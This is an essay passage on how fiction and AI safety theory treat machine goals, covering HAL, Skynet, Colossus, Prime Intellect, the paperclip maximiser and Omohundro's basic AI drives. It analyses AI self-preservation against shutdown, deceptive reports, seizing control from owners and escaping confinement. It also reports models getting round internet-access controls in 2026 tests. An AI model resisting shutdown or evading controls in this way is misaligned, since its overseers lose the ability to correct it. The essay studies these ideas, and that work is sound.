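Saberhagen began with this puzzle. In *The Berserker Story*, Saberhagen (1977) recalls that he had nearly finished plotting the story before he gave any thought to the enemy, and that he then typed the berserker's description off the top of his head. The idea wasn't entirely new, since SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* lists a 1948 story by Theodore Sturgeon about another machine programmed to wipe out organic life. A goal this simple suits a puzzle because the hero can't bargain with the enemy and has to outwit it.

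The later stories allow a kind of bargaining. Some people, whom the machines call "goodlife", stay alive by helping to kill others. This fits the machines' goal, since a berserker may destroy more life with a traitor's help than by killing him at once. It spares him only as long as he is useful.

### Colossus and the defence of the United States

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a fictional United States gives a computer irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. The president expects an unemotional machine to keep the country safer than people could. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and asks for a direct link. The machines soon exchange ideas too fast for anyone to follow, and the frightened governments cut the link. Each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the humans restore the connection. The governments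 give in, but thousands of people die anyway when the machines destroy the missiles.

The scientists then try to disable the warheads secretly during routine maintenance. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that they can talk in private. Colossus notices the sabotage, detonates a warhead that the engineers have tampered with, and punishes the country by having a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles.

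A machine built to prevent war could arrive at this policy by comparing expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human control carries a 20% chance of a war that kills a billion people, an expected loss of 200 million lives. If destroying one city kills five million people and frightens everyone else into obedience, the machine saves an expected 195 million lives. This conclusion depends on the threat working and on no less deadly threat being available, and Colossus could have begun by demolishing a stretch of desert.

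The arithmetic also works only if Colossus wants to prevent all war, but its makers wanted it to defend one country. Firing a missile at Los Angeles doesn't defend the United States in any ordinary sense. Either the goal has changed or it was always broader than the makers thought, as with Asimov's Machines, which went from protecting each human being to protecting humanity. By the end of the novel, Forbin can't be sure what Colossus wants, even though he knows exactly what he asked for.

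### The ocean on Solaris

The alien mind in Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is an ocean of living matter that covers almost the whole planet Solaris. Nobody gave the ocean its goal, so there are no instructions to consult. It builds enormous structures, some with an intricate symmetry, which collapse soon afterwards. Scientists have classified these structures for about a century and filled a library with theories. Some think the ocean is a genius absorbed in its own thoughts, and others think it is a kind of organ with no mind. When they send it identical signals, it never responds the same way twice, and often it doesn't respond at all.

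The scientists' firmest conclusion about the ocean on Solaris comes from astronomy. The planet orbits two suns, and calculations showed that its path should be unstable. Measurements showed that it is stable, so the ocean is apparently correcting the orbit. Almost any goal would give the ocean a reason to avoid falling into a sun, which is an example of instrumental convergence. The scientists might therefore have predicted the correction, but they can learn hardly anything from it about what the ocean wants.

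The psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station after the scientists there have bombarded the ocean with X-rays. Each of them now has a visitor, apparently made from his own memories. Kelvin wakes to find Harey, his wife, who killed herself years earlier. He sends her away in a rocket, and another Harey appears who remembers nothing about it.

The visitors could be an experiment on the scientists, a punishment for the X-rays, a present, or a meaningless reflex, like a plant turning towards a lamp. The scientists beam a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into the ocean, and after that, the visitors they destroy stop coming back. The ocean may have understood that the scientists were unhappy, or the beam may have disrupted whatever was producing the visitors. Each theory can explain why they stopped, so the change doesn't help anyone choose between them.

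### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

The scientists' difficulty has a mathematical basis. Let R(a) be the reward an agent gets from an action *a*. A reward function is like a utility function, except that it scores what an agent does at each step. The action that makes R(a) largest also makes −R(a) smallest, so an agent that maximises R acts exactly like one that minimises −R. If R(a) is the same for every action, any behaviour is optimal.

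Here are three possible explanations for Harey's return:

| What the ocean wants | Reward for sending Harey back | Reward for leaving Kelvin alone | How the ocean chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin to have company | 1 | 0 | It takes the highest reward |
| Kelvin to be left alone | −1 | 0 | It takes the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Both are equally good, so it can do either |

An ocean of any of these kinds could send Harey back, and could go on doing so for a hundred years.

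It is tempting to dismiss the ocean that always does the opposite of what it wants. People do fail to get what they want, though, and anyone who studies their preferences has to allow for this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blunders. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, then:

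p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can be made to fit any policy, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. So even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of wants, unless the observer assumes something about how that person plans.

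A machine that has to act on its guess about what a person wants could do very badly. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, such as that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and so never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse and plans against her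 own wants. The program for the opposite is hardly any longer, because it needs only two more minus signs.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. The length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

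Their conclusion still allows that people can sometimes know what others want. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine work out the rest from enough data.

Many programs that infer preferences make the modest assumption that people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the option's value. If someone picks tea over coffee 88 times out of 100, the ratio is 88/12, or about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2, so tea is worth about 2 units more to her than coffee. The assumption rules out the reversed explanation, that she prefers coffee and is trying to fail. But it breaks down when people repeatedly make the same mistake.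 For example, a program using it would infer that a smoker who keeps trying to give up wants to smoke.

An observer can also learn a lot about an agent that plans perfectly by watching it in many different situations. The clockwork droid and the machine that hates people behave the same way on a ship with few spare parts, but differently on a ship with plenty.

So the scientists on Solaris are worse off than people who study other people. They can't assume that the ocean plans well, or at all, and they have no second ocean for comparison. Lem also made their task harder than the mathematics requires by having the ocean never respond to a signal the same way twice. If it had responded consistently, a century of experiments would probably have ruled out many theories, though the scientists would still have needed some assumption to choose among the rest.

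### A mind that explains itself

In *Golem XIV*, which Lem published as a separate book in 1981, the mind can talk. The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists about evolution, human beings and itself. It explains that it has no personality of its own and adopts one so that people can talk to it. Another machine, Honest Annie, has even less to do with humans. Golem eventually stops speaking, and nobody finds out whether it has broken down, become something greater or lost interest.

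Lectures seem like better evidence of a mind's goals than symmetrical structures in an ocean, but a machine can give lectures for many reasons. It might enjoy teaching, or it might want people to leave it switched on while it works on something else. Golem makes its motives even harder to judge by saying that its friendly manner, which might have reassured its listeners, is a convenience. If they could assume that it was honest, the lectures would answer many of their questions, but the only evidence for its honesty is more of its behaviour.

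### HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), can talk, but people still disagree about why it kills. HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with the part. They discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It then kills Poole and three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

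The simplest explanation for HAL's behaviour is a malfunction. This is supported by an identical computer on Earth, which concludes that HAL was wrong about the antenna. But a malfunction might explain a wrong prediction without explaining a series of well-planned killings.

Apart from the killings and HAL's calm while carrying them out, little suggests malice. HAL never seems to want anyone to suffer. It tells Bowman, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," and adds that it knows about the plan to disconnect it. This suggests instrumental reasoning, since HAL can't complete the mission once the astronauts have switched it off. But this reading doesn't easily explain HAL's false report, which it makes before anyone has threatened it.

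In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) favours an explanation that accounts for the false report. HAL has to give the crew accurate information while hiding the mission's true purpose from them. In an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, mission control decides that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" had produced an "incompatible conflict". The finished film never states this outright, but it contains two hints. Just before reporting the fault, HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything strange about the mission. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that only HAL had known the mission's purpose during the voyage.

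The best reading probably combines this conflict with instrumental reasoning. The conflict led to the false report, the report led the astronauts to plan a disconnection, and the plan gave HAL a reason to kill them. Killing the crew would also have settled the original conflict, because HAL would have had nobody left to deceive. It would have been much easier for HAL to say that it wasn't allowed to discuss the mission, which would have been true and given little away. Like Asimov's Herbie, HAL gets into trouble partly because nobody gave it an acceptable way to decline to answer.

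Rojas compares HAL with OpenAI models that got around the controls on their internet access during security tests in July 2026. Some models gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others, with more reasoning effort, took increasingly risky steps to complete them. The comparison fits HAL's later treatment of the astronauts as obstacles better than it fits the conflict between HAL's instructions.

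### Skynet

The military computer Skynet never appears on screen in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). The audience learns about it from Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future repeating what he has heard. He says that the new defence computer "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side" and decided to exterminate them.

This line could describe a malfunction in which a computer built to identify threats misclassifies its own side as one, and everything else follows from that error. It could also describe a correct judgement, if people on both sides really were a danger to Skynet. The extermination camps that Reese describes suggest malice, because they seem to go well beyond self-defence.

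*Terminator 2* (1991) makes Skynet's motive clearer. As Rojas relates, a captured and reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet became self-aware and frightened humans tried to shut it down. Skynet launched missiles at Russia because it knew the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. AISafety.info reports the argument that extermination is an instrumental goal for Skynet, which kills people because they threaten its other goals. Neither film explains what those goals are. AISafety.info also notes that many people in AI safety dislike the comparison with these films.

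The second film supports the instrumental reading fairly strongly, but only for the first day of the war. Skynet then hunts people for decades, which a machine that hated them would also do. Telling the two motives apart would require seeing how Skynet treated people who couldn't threaten it, but the films never show any, because the human resistance keeps fighting and eventually wins. Even if Skynet killed a few unarmed survivors on an island, that might not settle the question, since a sufficiently cautious machine would do the same to stop their descendants from becoming a threat.

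## 1981 to 2006: minds more intelligent than their authors

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, could give a very intelligent character any goal he liked, but working out the best plan for achieving it would take as much intelligence as the character had. Lem didn't have this problem with the ocean on Solaris, because he never had to decide what it wanted.

In his introduction to "Bookworm, Run!", reprinted in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls starting with an easier case. The 1966 story is about Norman, a chimpanzee whose brain scientists have linked to a computer. An accident also gives him access to every file the US government holds, but he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. Vinge could write Norman because he had given him knowledge without much judgement. In one scene, Norman steals a light aircraft, remembers a warning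 against climbing steeply at low speed, does so anyway and plunges towards the ground.

He meant to follow this with "the important story", about a human with amplified intelligence. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the forum LessWrong, he later tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor who had worked out the Three Laws with Asimov. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

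### Showing the effects and leaving out the reasoning

Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) comes close to the story Campbell thought impossible. Two hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, hunt a rival called the Mailman, who has been secretly altering the programs that run the US government. To find him, they take over other people's computers until they control much of the world's computing power. Mr. Slippery can now follow millions of phone calls at once, and his old self seems like "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". When the government sends helicopter gunships to kill him, he changes their orders so they fire into an empty stretch of the Pacific. He also keeps a squad of soldiers going in circles by interfering with their maps.

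A reader can follow all of these tricks. A good hacker with enough time and access might think of any of them. Mr. Slippery is superhuman because he does them all at once, in fractions of a second. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a mind that is merely faster than ours as weakly superhuman. If it thought a million times as fast as its keepers, it would have about 2,700 years to think for each of their days, and he expects it would soon talk its way out of confinement. An author can imitate this kind of mind by spending a month on a decision the character makes in a millisecond.

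Vinge found "strong superhumanity" much harder to describe. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, an author won't arrive at a strongly superhuman mind's insights by spending a month on them either.

The Mailman turns out to be a program. A team at the National Security Agency wrote it to protect government computer systems and designed it to keep growing no matter what mistakes the systems' operators made. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy running. Erythrina says that it was protecting the system "from everyone—even its owners". This follows quite well from the design, since owners can switch a system off or damage it by accident. The design explains less well why a program that guards computers would take control of Venezuela, unless it wanted the computing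 power. Erythrina is also the only source for this explanation, and she has a reason to speak well of the program because she has adapted it to preserve her own mind.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that what followed would be beyond their understanding. He called this event the Singularity. He thought science fiction writers had noticed it early, as "an opaque wall across the future". In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason, he said that events beyond it are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

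In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge listed some ways for a novelist to avoid portraying superhuman minds. A great disaster can set technology back, or something can keep those minds offstage. In his own murder mystery, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters reach the far future and find that the rest of humanity has evolved and left the Earth behind, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

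*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) makes the wall part of the galaxy. Clute's (2020) introduction to the novel describes four zones. Near the galaxy's centre, thought is almost impossible. Earth lies in the next zone out, where conscious machines are very unlikely. Machines can be conscious in the zone beyond that, and in the outermost, the Transcend, minds can become something like gods. Vinge can therefore include these minds in the plot while setting most of the action where they can't function.

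In *A Fire Upon The Deep*, a human expedition to the Transcend opens an archive billions of years old and wakes the Blight, a mind whose only goal is to absorb the galaxy. Readers see civilisations fall and whole populations come under its control, but they never follow its reasoning. The novel opens, "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." Near the end, a character's mind briefly expands beyond the human. As matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* shows, the narrator gives up on describing this and proposes to "try metaphor and simile" instead. The character then stands on a beach where the grains of sand are stars.

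The novel is most convincing about how the disaster starts. SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep* quotes an alien who explains that there are countless recipes for working safely with creations that may be more intelligent than their makers. But people can test these recipes only in the Transcend, and there the recipes themselves become sentient. So the explorers are relying on one thing they can't understand to protect them from another. Anyone who used one superintelligence to check another would face this problem, even without the novel's zones.

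The enemy's long-term planning is weaker evidence of what such a mind could do. The Skroderiders are a peaceful, plant-like species that rides mechanical carts. Late in the novel, a character works out that their creator built them billions of years earlier in a way that lets the Blight turn them into traitors. It's a good surprise, but writing it took no superhuman foresight, because Vinge could decide on the betrayal and then go back and add the carts.

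### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Vinge's flatworm can know nothing about opera, but people could know something about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think that it would usually succeed. The term *Vingean uncertainty* describes this situation, in which an observer grows less confident about an agent's next action and more confident about where its actions will lead.

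Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
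| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Over 100 games, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91, perhaps from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. A spectator can predict this from the ratings before the first move, but can't predict from them which of the 20 legal moves White will play. Even a spectator who guessed each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time would get 40 in a row only about once in a trillion games.

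A thought experiment suggests that a forecast of a chess game's result need not be built up from forecasts of the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about the next move of either player, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that she gave a 1% chance, she suspects that the move is good for a reason she missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she suspects a blunder.

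She knows that Deep Blue has a goal and is good at achieving it, but she doesn't know this about RandomBlue. The forecast fails without both facts. A grandmaster who is letting her young son win will score well below 0.91, and her chess rating doesn't predict how she plays poker. On Solaris nobody knows the goal, so nobody can begin to make a forecast. The rating also summarises games already played, and a fictional superintelligence usually has no record except what its author says about it.

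Skill can also reach a maximum. An ordinary adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could play better or surprise her with a winning move.

An observer who doesn't know the goal may still recognise good design. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. They would then know something about its builders' abilities, but not whether it was safe to stay.

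### A machine that lets nobody die

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to agents that build other agents. An agent that builds a more intelligent one must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, is about a programmer in this position.

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence wants to build a computer that can pass for human, and he gives the machine, Prime Intellect, Asimov's Three Laws. It asks him to help it get round the inefficiencies in its hardware. According to TV Tropes, he knows that this will start a loop of self-improvement. Prime Intellect then exploits a physical effect that lets information cross very short distances instantly, which gives it unlimited power over matter and space. It remakes the world in an event called the Change. Afterwards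 nobody can die, and, according to the publisher's summary on LibraryThing, everyone receives whatever they say they want.

A simple calculation shows why the First Law would lead a powerful enough machine to something like the Change. If Prime Intellect had only cured ageing and disease, and each person still had a one in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 0.7%. Safer surroundings would only postpone the deaths. Because the First Law also covers inaction, a machine that could abolish physical danger would have to do it. A weaker machine under the same law would delight its makers by pulling people out of burning buildings.

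Lawrence knew the rules, as Deep Blue's programmers knew the rules of chess, and he could have correctly predicted that his machine would prevent deaths. But a chess program's goal covers the one thing spectators want to know, which is who wins. The Three Laws cover injury, orders and the robot's own survival, and leave out most of what people care about, so Lawrence could not foresee what the rest of the world would be like. Caroline, the main character, finds her endless and effortless life meaningless, and forgets this only in moments of violence.

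When he realises that he is losing control of the machine, he tries to correct it by adding two more rules with the same force as the First Law. By then it is too late for ordinary commands to help much. Reversing the Change would make billions of people mortal again, so the First Law overrides any order to do it. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams calls a problem in the novel a "Second Law lock-out" and attributes it to a mistake by the programmer, who lacked the benefit of later research on goal systems.

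Williams says in his notes on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* that he doesn't think its account of AI development is very realistic, and that the plot required it. The physical effect is the most convenient part, because it lets the machine go from the laboratory to omnipotence without anyone being able to interrupt it. Without the effect, Lawrence would have had time to watch the machine follow the laws in small ways, and perhaps to change his mind about them.

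### Scramblers and the use of consciousness

Prime Intellect talks to people and seems to care about them. The aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) also talk to people, but the human characters come to believe that the aliens are not conscious.

After thousands of alien probes burn up in the Earth's atmosphere, a spaceship with a small crew follows the trail to an enormous vessel that calls itself Rorschach. Rorschach speaks fluent English learned from human transmissions, but the crew's linguist concludes that it is matching patterns without understanding a word. The scramblers that live inside it have many limbs and extraordinary reflexes. One stays invisible to a man by moving only while his eyes jump from one point to another. Captured scramblers solve difficult problems, and the crew eventually decide that the creatures are far more intelligent than humans and have no conscious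 experience.

Watts's story makes two separate claims. The first is that a mind can pursue goals without being conscious. The second is that consciousness is unnecessary and uses a lot of resources, and that minds do better without it.

There is good reason to accept that goals don't require consciousness. Deep Blue steered its games towards victory, and we can recognise this without knowing whether it enjoyed them. Vinge had already written about unconscious agents. In *True Names*, the Mailman's most dangerous weapon is a simulated person called DON.MAC, who very nearly kills both hackers although, as Erythrina says, there is no living being behind the mask. She can tell because he fights without imagination. Watts drops that limitation in his scramblers, which are unconscious but imaginative.

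The claim that consciousness is a burden is much harder to defend. Watts takes his title from a real condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess where an object is far better than chance when asked. Their vision seems to work without awareness, but they generally have to be prompted to use it. A thirsty patient won't reach unprompted for a glass of water in the blind area, which suggests that conscious sight does something useful.

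The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that this inference is hasty. The patient doesn't experience the glass, but he also can't use the information about it freely in reasoning and planning. That lack of access alone might explain his behaviour, and some other creature might have the access without the experience. Block's point leaves scramblers possible, but it gives no reason to think they would be better off than we are.

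William James had raised a more general objection in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Things that damage the body mostly hurt, and things that sustain it mostly feel good. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, nothing would have led evolution to match them up this way, and burns could just as easily have felt pleasant. If feelings do affect behaviour in ways that keep animals alive, they don't seem useless. Feelings might instead merely accompany the brain processes that cause behaviour, but then removing the feelings would save no resources, and the scramblers would lose their advantage.

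The crew also have a theory about why Rorschach is hostile. Human broadcasts are full of people talking about themselves, which a mind without a self would work hard to decode and then find useless. It might therefore take them for an attack meant to waste its resources. But a mind that efficient would surely compare the effort of decoding the broadcasts with the effort of ignoring them, and crossing interstellar space to deal with a nuisance seems wasteful. The crew never confirm the theory.

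### Minds that keep humans around

Watts suggests that competition favours minds without consciousness. A similar argument can be made against the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012), which are some of the most attractive superintelligences in science fiction. The Minds run the starships and huge artificial habitats of the Culture, an interstellar society where humans live in comfort without money or any need to work. Educating Silicon, a blog that recommends the series, concedes that the AIs make the big decisions and that humanity is in some sense disempowered, but calls life there "pretty great".

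The Minds have no practical need of humans. They keep humans because they like them, or because they would think less of themselves if they didn't. In the terms used so far, human welfare is one of their final goals. Banks explains why in *Look to Windward* (2000). When builders try to make a perfect AI, without any trace of their own culture, it promptly leaves the physical universe, so the Minds that stay are the ones whose makers gave them some attachments.

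Banks also faces Vinge's difficulty. In *Excession* (1996), readers see the Minds' private messages, which are witty, suspicious and sometimes petty. The Minds sound like very clever people, and Banks describes little of the simulated universes where their more advanced thinking takes place.

Even if Minds like these could exist, they might not last. Vinge had doubts about a related case, machines kept safe by rules. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than machines without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous ones. He still found the idea of a willing servant wonderful, and imagined one that could satisfy a person's every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

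That figure allows a rough calculation. Suppose a Mind's resources grow by 2% a year if it reinvests everything, and that spending on humans reduces this growth in proportion. Careless Minds, which spend nothing on humans, start with 1% of all resources. The table shows how long they take to reach half.

| Share of resources that caring Minds spend on humans | Growth of caring Minds | Time until careless Minds hold half |
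|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% a year | About 4,700 years |
| 0.1% | 1.998% a year | About 234,000 years |

The Culture is roughly 10,000 years old in the novels, so if caring for humans put a Mind at a 5% disadvantage, the Minds that don't care would already have taken over. At 0.1% they would hardly have started, but they could still take over on the timescale of a galaxy billions of years old. A law requiring every ship to carry humans wouldn't solve the problem, because a Mind that didn't care about them could carry the minimum number and use as few resources as possible to keep them.

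Predicting a Mind's behaviour from selection doesn't require understanding how it thinks. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* suggests that people might foresee some posthuman behaviour from principles of selection and evolution, even if they were like ants beside the posthuman minds. But selection works only if the careless Minds are free to grow. The caring Minds in the calculation start with 99% of the resources and are intelligent enough to make the same calculation. If they noticed the problem in time, they could agree to stop any Mind that mistreated people or grew too fast.

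In Banks's *Excession*, the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, and refuse to call it by its chosen name. That may be enough to restrain a ship, but only if the ship cares about its reputation. The novel also shows how hard it would be to catch a determined cheat. Another ship, which most of the Culture takes for a harmless eccentric, has spent decades secretly turning itself into a factory for warships. It is on the Culture's side, but a Mind with worse intentions could have used the same disguise.

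## From 2003: the paperclip maximiser and the theory of instrumental goals

Banks's Minds look after people because they like them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence that is indifferent to people and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This paperclip maximiser has become the best-known example of a mind with an alien goal.

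Bostrom first uses the paperclip maximiser to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He later supposes that a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The superintelligence then turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes the version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the machine converts the Earth and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips". A rational maximiser would build the factories first and then make the paperclips.

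*Paperclip maximizer* (2022) credits Bostrom's paper with the first description and explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir up less feeling than curing cancer or winning a war. Other versions have more attractive goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes one that pursues its goal of more smiles by rearranging people's faces.

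The goal of making paperclips doesn't mention the Earth, so the example needs an argument for why the machine would take it.

### A chess robot that won't be unplugged

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, worked out much of that argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in February 2008, he argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

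Omohundro's main example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he predicts that a powerful enough chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even if it had no desire to commit crimes. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the arguments in their shortest form. Each argument is that the robot should try to get whatever helps it play better chess, or more of it. More computing power and extra copies of itself would help, and so would staying plugged in, because it can't play chess when it is unplugged.

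Improving itself is especially valuable to the robot because a better algorithm helps in every later game. Designers could lock it out of its own code, but Omohundro expects it to look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second program to do the calculations it can't do itself.

He also expects such machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers, after three moves it will be back where it started and $30 poorer. Competitors exploit only the mistakes they have noticed, but a machine that can inspect its own design could also fix the rest. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that never meets anyone who wants to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing its preferences.

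The exact wording of the goal matters too. A chess robot might keep a count of its wins in its memory. If its goal is to make that count as high as possible, it can stop playing and add to the count directly. Changing the count achieves nothing if the goal is to win actual games.

Real chess programs don't behave like Omohundro's robot. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) calls the worry about them misguided. Deep Blue never tried to stop anyone from switching it off because, in terms of the expected utility formula, its only actions were chess moves and its only outcomes were positions on a board. Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that knows it can be switched off and can act to prevent it. He does limit his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, but a system can be powerful at chess without meeting those conditions.

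### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with all sorts of goals fill in their tax returns, since it saves trouble, but hardly anyone feels driven to do it. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
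|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy can do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goal | An agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer | Others may offer it a better deal if it changes |
| Intelligence and knowledge | They lead to better decisions | Learning has costs, and an expert may be available |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | It may cost more to develop than it saves |
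| Resources | Matter and energy can become almost anything | Rivals may already have them |

There are exceptions to the usual instrumental goals. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that if two AIs share a goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to leave everything to the stronger. An AI's goal might also be to use as few resources as possible.

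Bostrom's argument that agents will seek resources is the most ambitious of the five. He thinks a machine with nobody to impress would still keep acquiring them, although status is part of the reason people usually want more than they need. With mature technology, one self-copying space probe could begin to colonise a large part of the universe, so reaching each extra star would take the machine almost no extra effort. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to defend it and to calculate what to do with it. This seems right for an agent that has such probes and no rivals. Bostrom says that an agent without the technology may find expansion a waste of effort, and that competition complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

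He uses the same reasoning in his 2014 book. According to a summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he treats these means as "good tricks" that a superintelligence would be likely to discover, whatever its goals. As with the clockwork droids, we can know what an agent will need without knowing how it will get it.

### A clip factory

A small example shows how strong the reasoning can be, and where it stops. A factory starts with one machine and has ten periods. In each period, every machine either makes one clip or builds one more machine. If the factory spends the first *k* periods building, it doubles its machines *k* times and makes clips in the periods that remain:

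clips = (10 − k) × 2^k

| Periods spent building | Machines | Periods left for clips | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a factory starts with one machine and runs for ten periods, and each machine can make either one clip or one new machine per period. Making clips from the start yields 10, while building machines for the first eight periods yields 2 × 2⁸ = 512. So a factory whose only goal is to make clips should make none for most of its existence. A visitor in the eighth period would see 128 machines building another 128, and might reasonably conclude that its goal was to make machines.

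The same plan works for a factory whose goal is to make staples. For eight periods the two factories would have looked the same to an observer, though someone who knew the thesis could have predicted what both would do.

The plan is no use to an agent that wants exactly five clips, because one machine can make them in five periods and then stop. But Bostrom points out that an agent that wants 32 clips can't be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it might go on gathering resources in order to check. Suppose the five-clip agent is 99% sure, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it never has a reason to stop. If avoiding the effort of a check matters as much to it as a tenth of a percentage point of confidence, it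 stops after one. A limited goal therefore limits what an agent does only if the agent also puts some value on leaving things alone, or at least on saving effort.

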